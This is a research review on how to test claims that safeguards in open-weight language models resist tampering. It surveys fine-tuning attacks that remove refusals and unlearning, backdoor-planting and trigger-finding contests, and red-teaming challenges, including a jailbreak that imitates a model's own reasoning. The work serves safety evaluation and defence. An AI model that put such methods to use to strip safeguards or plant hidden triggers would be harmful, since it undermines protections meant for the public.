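One form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be susceptible to a particular jailbreak, caused the most harm on 14 of the 21 models, but other attacks caused more on the other seven. A tester who relied on a single attack would have underestimated the risk for some models.

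The search has to stay within the limits of the claim. If a developer claims resistance to 20 attempts, a search with 40 trials on the released model goes beyond the claim. The tester could find good settings on a similar model and then use the 20 permitted attempts on the released model. Attacks that exceed the limits are still worth publishing, but as tests of a broader claim.

When testing a technique rather than one particular checkpoint, it is only fair to tune the defence as well. Hossain and colleagues did this for two defences, using a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. On Qwen3-8B, a tuned version of the defence Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength LoRA attack, however, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

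### Repeat the runs

Fine-tuning involves chance, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time, as it did against TAR. A few failures therefore don't rule out an attack that often works. If an attack fails five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing all five times. After 20 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

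Each of TamperBench's 40 trials uses different settings, so the trials don't show how much results vary between runs with the same settings. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs, even after a search over settings.

Picking the best of many trials also exaggerates success if the scores are noisy. Suppose 40 attacked models all have a true harmfulness of 0.70, but measurement error gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.81 on average. The tester should therefore score the highest-scoring model again on new questions.

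If one run produces a model that really is more harmful than the others, an attacker can keep that model and discard the rest. A fair report gives that model's score on new questions, along with the range of scores across all runs.

### Apply a utility bound

A search for the most harmful model may select a broken one unless it limits how much ability the model can lose. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B maximised its harmfulness score but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The attack therefore removed more than four-fifths of the model's ability above guessing. Such a model may comply with every harmful request but be too weak to give much useful help.

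In the main results, they allowed a drop of at most 10% of the starting score, which is 4.5 points for a model that starts at 45%. But they used only 560 questions, and chance alone can move a score near 45% by about four points either way, so some attacks will land on the wrong side of the limit. A tester can reduce this problem with little extra compute by running the full benchmark on the few attacked models that matter most.

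The result also depends on which model's score is used to set the limit. The released TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, so an attacked version could pass with about 16%, whereas an attacked version of the undefended model needed about 40%. A limit set relative to the treated model tests whether the attack did further damage. The tester also has to compare the attacked model with the undefended model to find out whether the attacker ends up with a capable one.

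Whether an attacker needs to preserve general ability is also debatable. Someone who wants help with one narrow task may not care whether the model can still do mathematics, and Hossain and colleagues accept that not every successful attack has to meet their limit. They therefore also published results with a 20% limit and with no limit. Relaxing the limit to 20% made the worst attacks on two of the smaller Qwen models noticeably more harmful.

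*TamperTest* uses no cut-off, and instead multiplies safety by ability at regular points during the attack:

score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × average accuracy on general tests

TAR came last of eleven models by this measure, with 0.145, compared with 0.297 for circuit breaking and 0.321 for LAT. Its average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average ability was only 0.144. That safety score means the model answered about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, when random guessing would score 25%. The model was probably failing to give answers in the required form. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem on MMLU-Pro, where TAR wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter in 22% of its replies. When they had another model judge what TAR meant, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the undefended model's. A tester should read a sample of the replies before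 concluding from a very low score that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Include an untreated control

The tester should run the same attacks on the model without the safeguard, because a high harmfulness score after an attack, such as 0.87, doesn't by itself show whether the defence helped. Hossain and colleagues' five defended models are all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct serves as the control.

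| Model | Worst-case harmfulness | Refusals after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 9–13% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | 18% |
| Circuit breaking | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| LAT | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| ReFAT | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |

CRL made almost no difference to the worst case. It did somewhat better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against 0.35 for the undefended model, so it may give some protection against accidents. TAR made refusals last longer but greatly reduced the model's ability.

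Part of any small difference may come from the grader. The table's scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which gave CRL and the undefended model the same average, 0.85, across the malicious attacks. With a smaller grading model that testers can run themselves, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, so a defence that helps according to only one grader needs closer examination.

A defended model has to be compared with an undefended version of the same base model. *TamperTest* compares defended versions of Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, a later model. LAT leads that model by only 0.321 to 0.316, on tests of 100 questions each, so the difference could easily come from the base model or from chance. Comparing models of different sizes causes a similar problem. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84. The two refused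 about equally often, and the smaller one scored lower because its answers were worse.

A control can also show that a defence did not cause a drop in a model's performance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost most of its MMLU-Pro score after Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL, which trains a model on rewritten text. When they trained the model on the original text instead, its score fell at least as much. The damage therefore seems to have come from the training data or settings rather than the rewriting.

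### Report the attacks that failed

If testers publish only their successes, readers can't tell whether a safeguard failed on the first attack or the fortieth. They may also assume that nobody has tried an approach when several groups have tried it and given up. Hossain and colleagues report the average across malicious attacks as well as the worst case, because the average indicates roughly how much an attacker would have to search. But as the TAR results showed, the average shouldn't replace the worst case.

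A useful record of a failed attack includes the type of attack, its budget, the settings tried, the number of runs, how much general ability the model lost, and the result of the same attack on a control model without the safeguard. If the attack also fails on the control, its failure is not evidence that the safeguard works.

Testers should also record how hard they tried. In TamperBench, the embedding attack did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But each run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used a single group of settings without searching for better ones. Schwinn and Geisler had much more success with the same kind of attack on the circuit-breaker models, so TamperBench's mild result is weak evidence of resistance.

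Complete records would also reduce the work needed for later tests. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which attack settings a good test needs and which are redundant. Large collections of results, including failures, could help researchers find out.

### Whether tampering results predict other attacks

No tester can try every prompt, so it would be useful if tampering attacks gave some warning of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on eight methods for suppressing biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added the released TAR replacement, then attacked all 65 models with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best checkpoint from each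 method, and its conversation score before the attacks.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
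| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A tester who used only prompts would have missed this and concluded that most of the methods worked. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

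Fine-tuning attacks gave a fairly good cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two malicious fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the team members linked to the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. If fine-tuning restores little knowledge to an unlearned model, prompts will probably restore little too, but the five exceptions mean this isn't guaranteed.

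Predicting how well a prompt attack will do is harder. Milder forms of tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work best on the same models as the prompt attacks did, but the relationship was weaker for the private attack. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was useful but modest, with the predictions explaining about 69% of the variation between models instead of 59%.

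The results of the eleven attacks also overlapped a great deal. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in their success, and the best predictions usually came from combining attacks of different types. A tester with a small budget should therefore choose a few attacks from different families instead of many versions of one.

These 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from the same base model and most are successive checkpoints from only eight methods. Che and colleagues also tested nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

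Fine-tuning may also not be the most effective attack on safeguards designed specifically to resist it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such defences can fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning. For these models, a tester can't treat the fine-tuning result as the worst case and should run other kinds of attack as well.

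## Contests built on released models

People may have little reason to attack a released checkpoint, and a thorough test can take thousands of runs. A contest encourages them to try by offering a prize, a deadline, a common score and a public record of who achieved what. If nobody succeeds, that should be better evidence than no reports of success after a plain release, because the organisers know roughly how many people tried.

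OpenAI's 2025 contest on its open model gpt-oss-20b drew more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Turkmenportal reports that teams were limited to five people, so more than 2,000 of those participants probably submitted nothing.

### Testing safeguards and testing detectors

In some contests, entrants attack a model that someone has tried to make safe, or compete to build the best protection. In others, the organisers deliberately make a model unsafe and ask entrants to find or remove the flaw. They usually plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger.

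The organisers of a backdoor contest know which backdoors they planted, so they can tell when a detection method has missed one. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of the flaws in an ordinary safeguarded model. However, a backdoor contest can only test claims about detection methods, since nobody has claimed that the backdoored model is safe.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge included both types, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*. In one track, entrants looked for the triggers of thousands of trojans in a language model. In the other, they tried to get specific bad behaviour out of a model trained to avoid it. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* lists 121 participants for the large-model version of the trojan track and 188 for the smaller-model version. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* reports that only 16 and 26 entries, respectively, made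 the final rankings.

### Five poisoned models at SaTML 2024

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held alongside SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests. They also poisoned a quarter of the safety training data, so that each copy would comply with any request followed by a certain string of characters. Entrants received all five models and had to find a string for each one.

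The organisers added each submitted string to 2,300 private questions and scored the replies with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. A team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models, and lower was better. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4, about 91% of the drop produced by the planted triggers.

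The two best teams relied on having five closely related models. Training had changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than those of other tokens, so the teams could find likely trigger tokens by comparing the models. For four of the models, this cut the winning team's search from 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Someone who downloads a single suspicious model is unlikely to have four related models to compare it with, so the result is a weaker success for backdoor detection than it appears.

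The score also didn't measure whether a team had found the backdoor. On the fourth model, the runner-up recovered the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and scored −5.2. The winning team scored −7.1 with a string that shared no tokens with the trigger. A month before the deadline, the organisers had revealed that some triggers were readable English, which helped the runner-up with another trigger.

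Rando and colleagues doubt that such contests are worth the effort, because they say organisers get little in return and it is unclear whether the findings advance research. But they released the poisoned models and data so that others can test new methods, and asked for methods that don't need a comparison model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of poisoning within the suspicious model itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a tester may be able to extract those examples, and triggers produce distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and internal attention.

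### Backdoor contests in 2026

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released a much harder puzzle. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, and in a 7-billion-weight model for practice. Entrants could download the weights or use a hosted service that returned the models' answers and activations. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard relays that about 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

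The first large model's trigger was a grid of letters and dots representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Given such a grid, the model computed the next position. One entrant spent about a month working with prompts and activations without success, then found the trigger on the last day by comparing the model's weights with those of the original model.

Access to the weights didn't always lead to the right answer. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes how two entrants used the full weights to find strings that made each large model repeat a particular word. They ran sensible controls, finding that the same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3 and that a word found for one model didn't work well on another. Yet their answer for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. They had warned that they were unsure of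 it and had no principled way to tell a planted backdoor from a quirk or a side effect of their own methods. A contest with a known answer can expose such mistakes, which would probably go unnoticed in an audit of an ordinary model.

A planted flaw can also work differently from how the organisers intended. The practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but often responded to any mention of pi. Entrants may also find clues outside the model. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* describes a team that drew ideas for triggers from the organisers' public profiles.

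In the Anti-BAD Challenge, which also ended in February 2026, entrants tried to remove backdoors rather than find them. According to the challenge's *Starter Kit*, they received three backdoored models for each of six tasks. They had no training data and no clean model for comparison. The winner scored 90.98 overall, according to the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) leaderboard, while models that had never had a backdoor scored 87.45.

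Removing a backdoor can't make a model cleaner than one that never had it, so the winner must have gained points some other way, most likely by doing the ordinary tasks better. Even the organisers' simple baseline, which averages the weights of the backdoored models, beat the clean models on both text-generation tasks. Averaging also requires several related models, the same unrealistic advantage as at SaTML. Without the clean models' scores, readers could easily have mistaken 90.98 for a measure of how thoroughly the winner had removed the backdoors.

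The choice of formula can also change the ranking. Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gives the score as accuracy on clean inputs minus the rate at which the backdoor fires, but the leaderboard uses the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation. Suppose one entry has perfect accuracy and a backdoor that fires 40% of the time, while another has 79% accuracy and a backdoor that fires 21% of the time. The first entry wins by subtraction, 60 to 58, but the second wins by geometric mean, 79 to about 77, if mitigation means the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor.

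### SemEval-2025: unlearning hidden documents

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between unlearning methods. The organisers trained two open OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion weights, to memorise short stories, invented personal details and real biographies. They released the models with one set of documents to forget and another to keep. Twenty-four teams then developed methods for making the models forget the first set without damaging their memory of the second.

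The organisers used other documents for the final test and kept them private. Teams submitted their code, which the organisers ran within a time limit. To submit finished models, teams would have needed the private documents, and they could then have cheated by training the original OLMo only on the documents to keep. Few teams had tested their code on a similar system, so the organisers had to modify almost all of it by hand.

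The final score averaged three numbers. One combined 12 measures of whether the model could complete or answer questions about the documents. Another was the model's accuracy on MMLU. The third measured how well an attacker could tell from the model's loss whether it had trained on a document:

privacy score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

AUC is 0.5 when the attacker can only guess and 1 when the attacker always ranks the training documents correctly. The table gives the results for three teams on the larger model.

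| Team | Forgetting and keeping | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 (disqualified) |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 (first place) |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 (second place) |

The team SHA256 had the highest final score, but its method nearly destroyed the model's general knowledge. The organisers disqualified it for scoring below the MMLU minimum of 0.371, three-quarters of the original model's 0.494. Most other entries stayed above the minimum, which Ramakrishna and colleagues took as a sign that teams had tuned their methods to avoid falling below it. A minimum score therefore excludes ruined models but also lets teams tune their methods to score just above it. Even the winning model reportedly produced garbage for certain prompts.

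ZJUKLAB's privacy score implies an AUC of about 0.976 or 0.024, because the formula gives both the same score. The model may have kept traces of the documents, or the training may have pushed its loss on them so high that they stood out. The team concluded in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that the privacy score and the measure of text overlap aren't enough to judge whether unlearning has succeeded.

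The contest had no attackers, so nobody fine-tuned the winning models to test whether the documents could be recovered. Deeb and Roger had run that test on earlier methods. The models had also memorised the documents through fine-tuning, which can make them easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. The winning method may therefore fail to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, even if it is good at this task.

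### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). On the same day, it opened a three-week contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, with ten prizes of $50,000. The prizes were for "novel" vulnerabilities (Weedon, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, 2025). Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories chose the winners.

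Nils Durner, another participant, describes an entry by Charles Ye and a teammate, a jailbreak that used text imitating the model's own reasoning about its rules. The pair trained a classifier on the model's activations and found that it labelled the planted text as the model's own reasoning. This finding helped to explain why the jailbreak worked, and they couldn't have made it with only hosted access to the model. The jailbreak also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

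But looking for new flaws is a poor way to measure how safe a model is. Entrants had little reason to report that a known attack still worked or that a promising one had failed. Without a common score, the results can't show whether gpt-oss-20b is easier to break than other models. OpenAI promised to publish a report and an evaluation dataset based on the contest, according to Analytics India Magazine, but neither seems to have appeared.

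### Contests on hosted models

Contests on hosted models are often much larger. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800.

The organisers of a hosted contest can record every attempt, including the failures. When entrants work on their own copies of a model, their failed attacks usually go unrecorded unless the rules require entrants to report them. A hosted contest can also include models whose developers would never release the weights.

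Entrants without the weights can't test whether a safeguard survives tampering. Gray Swan kept the models anonymous during its contest, so entrants couldn't compare their results with a particular developer's claims. A contest may limit entrants to a service even when the model's weights are public. A winner's account from CSET describes a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in which entrants attacked a version of OLMo through interfaces the organisers supplied, while a separate model enforced the safety rules.

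### How the rules affect the results

Prizes determine what people look for. In another Gray Swan contest, the organisers split $3,000 per model among everyone who broke it. One model was broken 1,723 times, so each success earned $1.74. Such small payments encourage people to repeat easy attacks, whereas OpenAI's $50,000 prizes encouraged polished reports on a few new attacks. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a bounty that doubled daily until 20 July 2026, which gave anyone who solved the challenge early a reason to delay submitting.

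Computing costs also limit who can enter. The SaTML organisers gave computing grants to all five teams that applied, and two of the three winning teams couldn't have taken part without one. A contest on a very large model may go unsolved because few people can afford to run the model.

Repeated rounds let teams improve their methods, but teams also learn something about the hidden test from every score. Organisers can limit this by restricting submissions and changing the models for the final round. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* allowed three entries a day per track during development, but only five in total on the new models in the final test. Between the two phases, the winner's score fell by 2.1 points and the clean models' score fell by 3.1, so the winner doesn't seem to have tuned its method too closely to the first set of models. But feedback is useful only if teams ask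 for it. The SaTML organisers offered a practice round on part of the private test and received three entries, two of them invalid.

An automatic judge is consistent, but entrants may learn to fool it. At SaTML, they had the reward model that would score them. In the 2023 attack track, software ranked the entries first, but human evaluation decided the order of the top ten (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*). Human judges can catch attacks that only look successful, but they may also have a stake in the result, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped judge flaws in OpenAI's own model. The organisers of the July 2026 bounty published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the bounty opened, so that nobody had to trust them not to change it later.

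Finally, organisers must decide whether to publish the winning attacks. The Anti-BAD organisers required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its biology questions, but required the invited testers to keep everything they found confidential. Such secrecy leaves the public with only the company's account of what happened. It makes sense for a hosted model that OpenAI can repair, but it protects less once a model's weights are public.

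### Effect on developers' claims

None of these contests clearly led a developer to change a published safety claim. Most couldn't have, because the backdoor contests tested models that nobody had called safe, and SemEval compared new methods with one another.

OpenAI's contest came closest, but it didn't test the company's main claim about the release. OpenAI had argued that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because existing ones nearly matched it on most tests, even after OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it. The contest used the smaller model and rewarded any new flaw, so even a serious jailbreak would not have disproved that claim. An outside review by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had more effect. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's account of those tests. OpenAI added results for a version trained only to stop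 refusing and explained why it had used one of the benchmarks, but it still hasn't published clear criteria for when a model's capability counts as "High".

Without a prize to win, Qi and colleagues got TAR's developers to change their claim from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds". They succeeded because they attacked a specific checkpoint under a stated threat model. A contest could test a claim like the rewritten *Deep Ignorance* one in the same way. The organisers would release the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, and offer a prize for the first attack that restored half the difference in their scores on private questions without ruining the model. They would have to run the entrants' training code themselves, as at SemEval, because they couldn't otherwise check how much computing each team used. The filtered subject should be harmless, such as ordinary medicine, so that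 the winning entry doesn't contain dangerous knowledge.

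## What a broken or surviving checkpoint shows

One successful attack within the stated budget refutes a claim that no such attack works. Failed attacks cannot prove the claim, but they can make it more probable. How much more depends on who tried, how hard they tried, and how much their attacks differed.

### What a break refutes

A break shows that one checkpoint failed at one attack budget. Whether it also counts against the method depends on its cause. The original TAR checkpoint's weakness to chat markers disappeared when the developers retrained the model on corrected data, so that fault was in the checkpoint. But the retrained checkpoint still failed against fine-tuning that began with smaller updates. If TAR's resistance depends on unstable early training, as Qi and colleagues suspect, another model trained with the same recipe would probably fail the same way, so this break would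 count against the method too.

The case against a method is stronger when it fails on several base models. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and attacked all 21 resulting models. After malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) had average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. One unlucky training run can't explain these results, although an error in the rebuilt code could.

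A method may also fail for one developer and work for another. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, whereas it clearly reduced biology knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* models. They suggest the details of the filter matter. But model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the method failed or the developer applied it badly.

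Other attacks succeed without contradicting the claim. A filtered model that answers from a document in the prompt may still lack the knowledge itself. Qi and colleagues also distinguish between preventing ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident and preventing adversaries from removing it deliberately. An adversary's success refutes only a claim about adversaries. Hossain and colleagues note that their main test used stronger attackers than the developers of several defences had in mind. An attack outside the developer's threat model may still matter a great deal for public safety, because real attackers won't limit themselves to what the developer anticipated. It shows that the claim was too narrow to be reassuring, without showing that it was false.

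A higher score after an attack may not mean that the safety technique has been broken. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 sample questions to find a change to their models' internal activations that would make the models answer correctly. This attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple choice, but failed when the models never saw the options together. Recovered knowledge should have raised both scores. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general habits for answering multiple-choice questions.

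### How much survival is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of safeguards like the one under test are durable, meaning they withstand every attack within the claim's limits. Suppose also that a durable safeguard has a 95% chance of passing the whole round of testing, with the other 5% allowing for testers' mistakes, and that each competent attacker has a 30% chance of breaking a weak one.

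Out of 1,000 such safeguards, 200 are durable and 190 of those survive. The other 800 are weak, and 560 of them survive a single attacker. A safeguard that has survived one attacker is therefore durable with a probability of 190/750, or about 25%, barely more than before the test. For *n* independent attackers, the formula is

P(durable, given survival) = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7^*n*)

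The probability reaches about 50% only after four attackers. After ten, about 23 of the 800 weak safeguards are left, and the probability is about 89%.

The attackers' skill matters more than their number. If each attacker had a 70% chance of breaking a weak safeguard, three failed attacks would provide as much evidence as ten by the weaker attackers. The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions, as the table shows for ten attackers.

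| Change to the assumptions | Probability that the safeguard is durable |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Only 5% of such safeguards are durable | 64% |
| Attackers who succeed report it only half the time | 55% |
| 40% of weak safeguards have flaws that none of the ten could find | 37% |
| There is an even chance that all ten tried or that nobody did | 32% |
| Nobody tried | 20% |

A starting figure of 5% may be closer to the truth than 20%, given how many published defences have failed.

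In the 37% row, the attackers think alike, so none of them can find a flaw that one of them can't. Each still has a 30% chance, on average, of breaking a weak safeguard, because each breaks half of those whose flaws they could find. But even a hundred such attackers would leave the probability at 37%. SIKE survived for eleven years for much the same reason, until someone applied a theorem that earlier attackers had overlooked.

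People who test model safeguards often share tools, and the same names recur. Three of the six researchers who tested the RMU checkpoint also tested TAR. Stephen Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, is also an author of TamperBench and of the study that compared eight unlearning methods. Sharing expertise improves each test, but two papers from the same circle shouldn't count as evidence from two independent attackers.

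Another problem is that attacks can go unreported. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so readers don't know what value of *n* to use. Someone who wants to misuse the model has good reason to keep a success quiet. The number of downloads doesn't help readers estimate *n*, because most people who download a model never attack it. *Deep Ignorance* went a long time after its release without a reported break, but how much that showed depended on how many groups had seriously tried to break it.

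A checkpoint can also survive because it learns poorly. *Deep Ignorance* guarded against this by training matched models. This explanation was harder to rule out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested SGTM, a training method that tries to confine dangerous knowledge to weights the developer can then delete. The SGTM model resisted fine-tuning, but it was also slightly worse at predicting general text than the filtered models. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that predicted general text as badly as the SGTM model did. SGTM was still robust, so its general weakness doesn't explain the result. Outsiders can run the same check on other methods if developers release intermediate checkpoints.

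### From small models to large ones

Even a well-supported result applies to one model of one size, but some effects of filtering carry over to larger models. Marosi and Antal withheld most of the training signal for particular skills and measured how much longer models took to acquire them. They used measurements on models with 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict the delay for six skills in 7-billion-weight models, with a mean error of 0.058 nats of prediction loss. A developer could use such forecasts to estimate how far a large model will lag in the filtered skills at release.

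Marosi and Antal found that the amount of data an attacker needs to undo that ignorance depends on how good a model with the same general ability would have been at the skill if its developer had withheld nothing. They measured skill in logits, a scale on which one step up from a 50% probability is about 73%, and the attacker's data as a share of what a new model would need. Once the unfiltered model would have passed the attacker's target, each further logit cut that share about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold for text describing molecules. A filter that withstands attack on a weak model may therefore fail quickly on a strong one.

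The filtered model's own score barely predicts this. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored close to the minimum for the withheld skill. The higher-scoring model was easier to retrain in only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Their measure based on the unfiltered model ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. Two checkpoints near chance on WMDP could therefore differ widely in how long they would withstand an attack, which is another reason to release the unfiltered twin.

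Comparisons between methods can also change with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, RMU's resistance to attack fell faster than filtering's as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to overcome document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, as to overcome RMU. The difference would have been smaller on much smaller models.

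### From benchmarks to real misuse

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in because its models were too small to do anything dangerous enough to measure. Casper and colleagues interpret the existing evidence as showing that filtering works durably for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics. Medicine is a whole field, but the knowledge behind a particular weapon may be a narrow topic, so success with medicine could make filtering look better than it is. However, O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous documents to be much harder to collect than the papers they used in their attacks, which would help the defender. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good understanding of how the effort of collecting documents relates to the attack's success.

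Multiple-choice scores can also hide large differences in what a model can do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models scored near chance on two medical exams whether the researchers removed whole documents or only individual tokens. When the models answered health questions in their own words, removing tokens made the answers about ten times less correct, while removing documents did much less damage.

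Neither kind of test measures everything a model would need to help someone carry out a dangerous project. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such help may require interpreting images and using software tools, neither of which WMDP covers. A broken checkpoint that scores 50% could therefore be useless to an attacker. An attacker who has the right papers could still get help from a surviving checkpoint that scores 25%. Only trials on realistic tasks, with and without the model, could directly measure how much it helps.

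### From today's attacks to later ones

O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attack might recover more. Most of the evidence also comes from one family of attacks, fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including deleting weights, merging it with another model and storing its weights at lower precision. They write that nobody has yet studied these as attacks on methods designed to resist tampering. A model that has survived only fine-tuning is untested against these other changes.

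A released checkpoint stays the same while attackers improve. A report that a checkpoint survived should therefore give the date and the kinds of attack tried, and someone should repeat the tests when better attacks appear. This matters more now that an AI model has found a flaw in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. Such models could also make thorough testing much cheaper, which would raise both the number of attackers and the chance that each finds a flaw.

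### Whether release has made claims more reliable

Outsiders have challenged all four of the main releases, although the time they took varied a great deal.

| Release | First published | Outside challenge | Delay | Did testers need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Spring 2024 | By October 2024 | About 6 months | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024, with embeddings | 1 month | Yes |
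| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | August 2024, with human testers | 2 months | No, chat access was enough |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | Yes for fine-tuning, no for the loss of ordinary abilities |
| *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | October 2026 | 14 months | Yes |

Testers needed the weights to correct claims about modification and hidden knowledge, but they could often correct claims about refusals or general ability without them. Even the shortest delay would have been long enough for another developer to adopt a faulty safeguard.

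The circuit-breaker project is a rare case where a released model can be compared with a withheld one. Outsiders refuted the developers' figure for embedding attacks on the released Llama 3 model within about a month. The similar figure for Cygnet, the private model, has not been refuted because nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the test. This is only one pair of models, and Cygnet's true figure could be close to the published one, but the comparison shows how an unreleased model can keep a better reputation simply because fewer people can test it.

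TAR is the clearest case of developers narrowing a claim in response to outside tests. In the final version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developers thank several of the researchers who broke the model. But they narrowed the abstract more than the rest of the paper, where they still call tamper resistance "a tractable problem".

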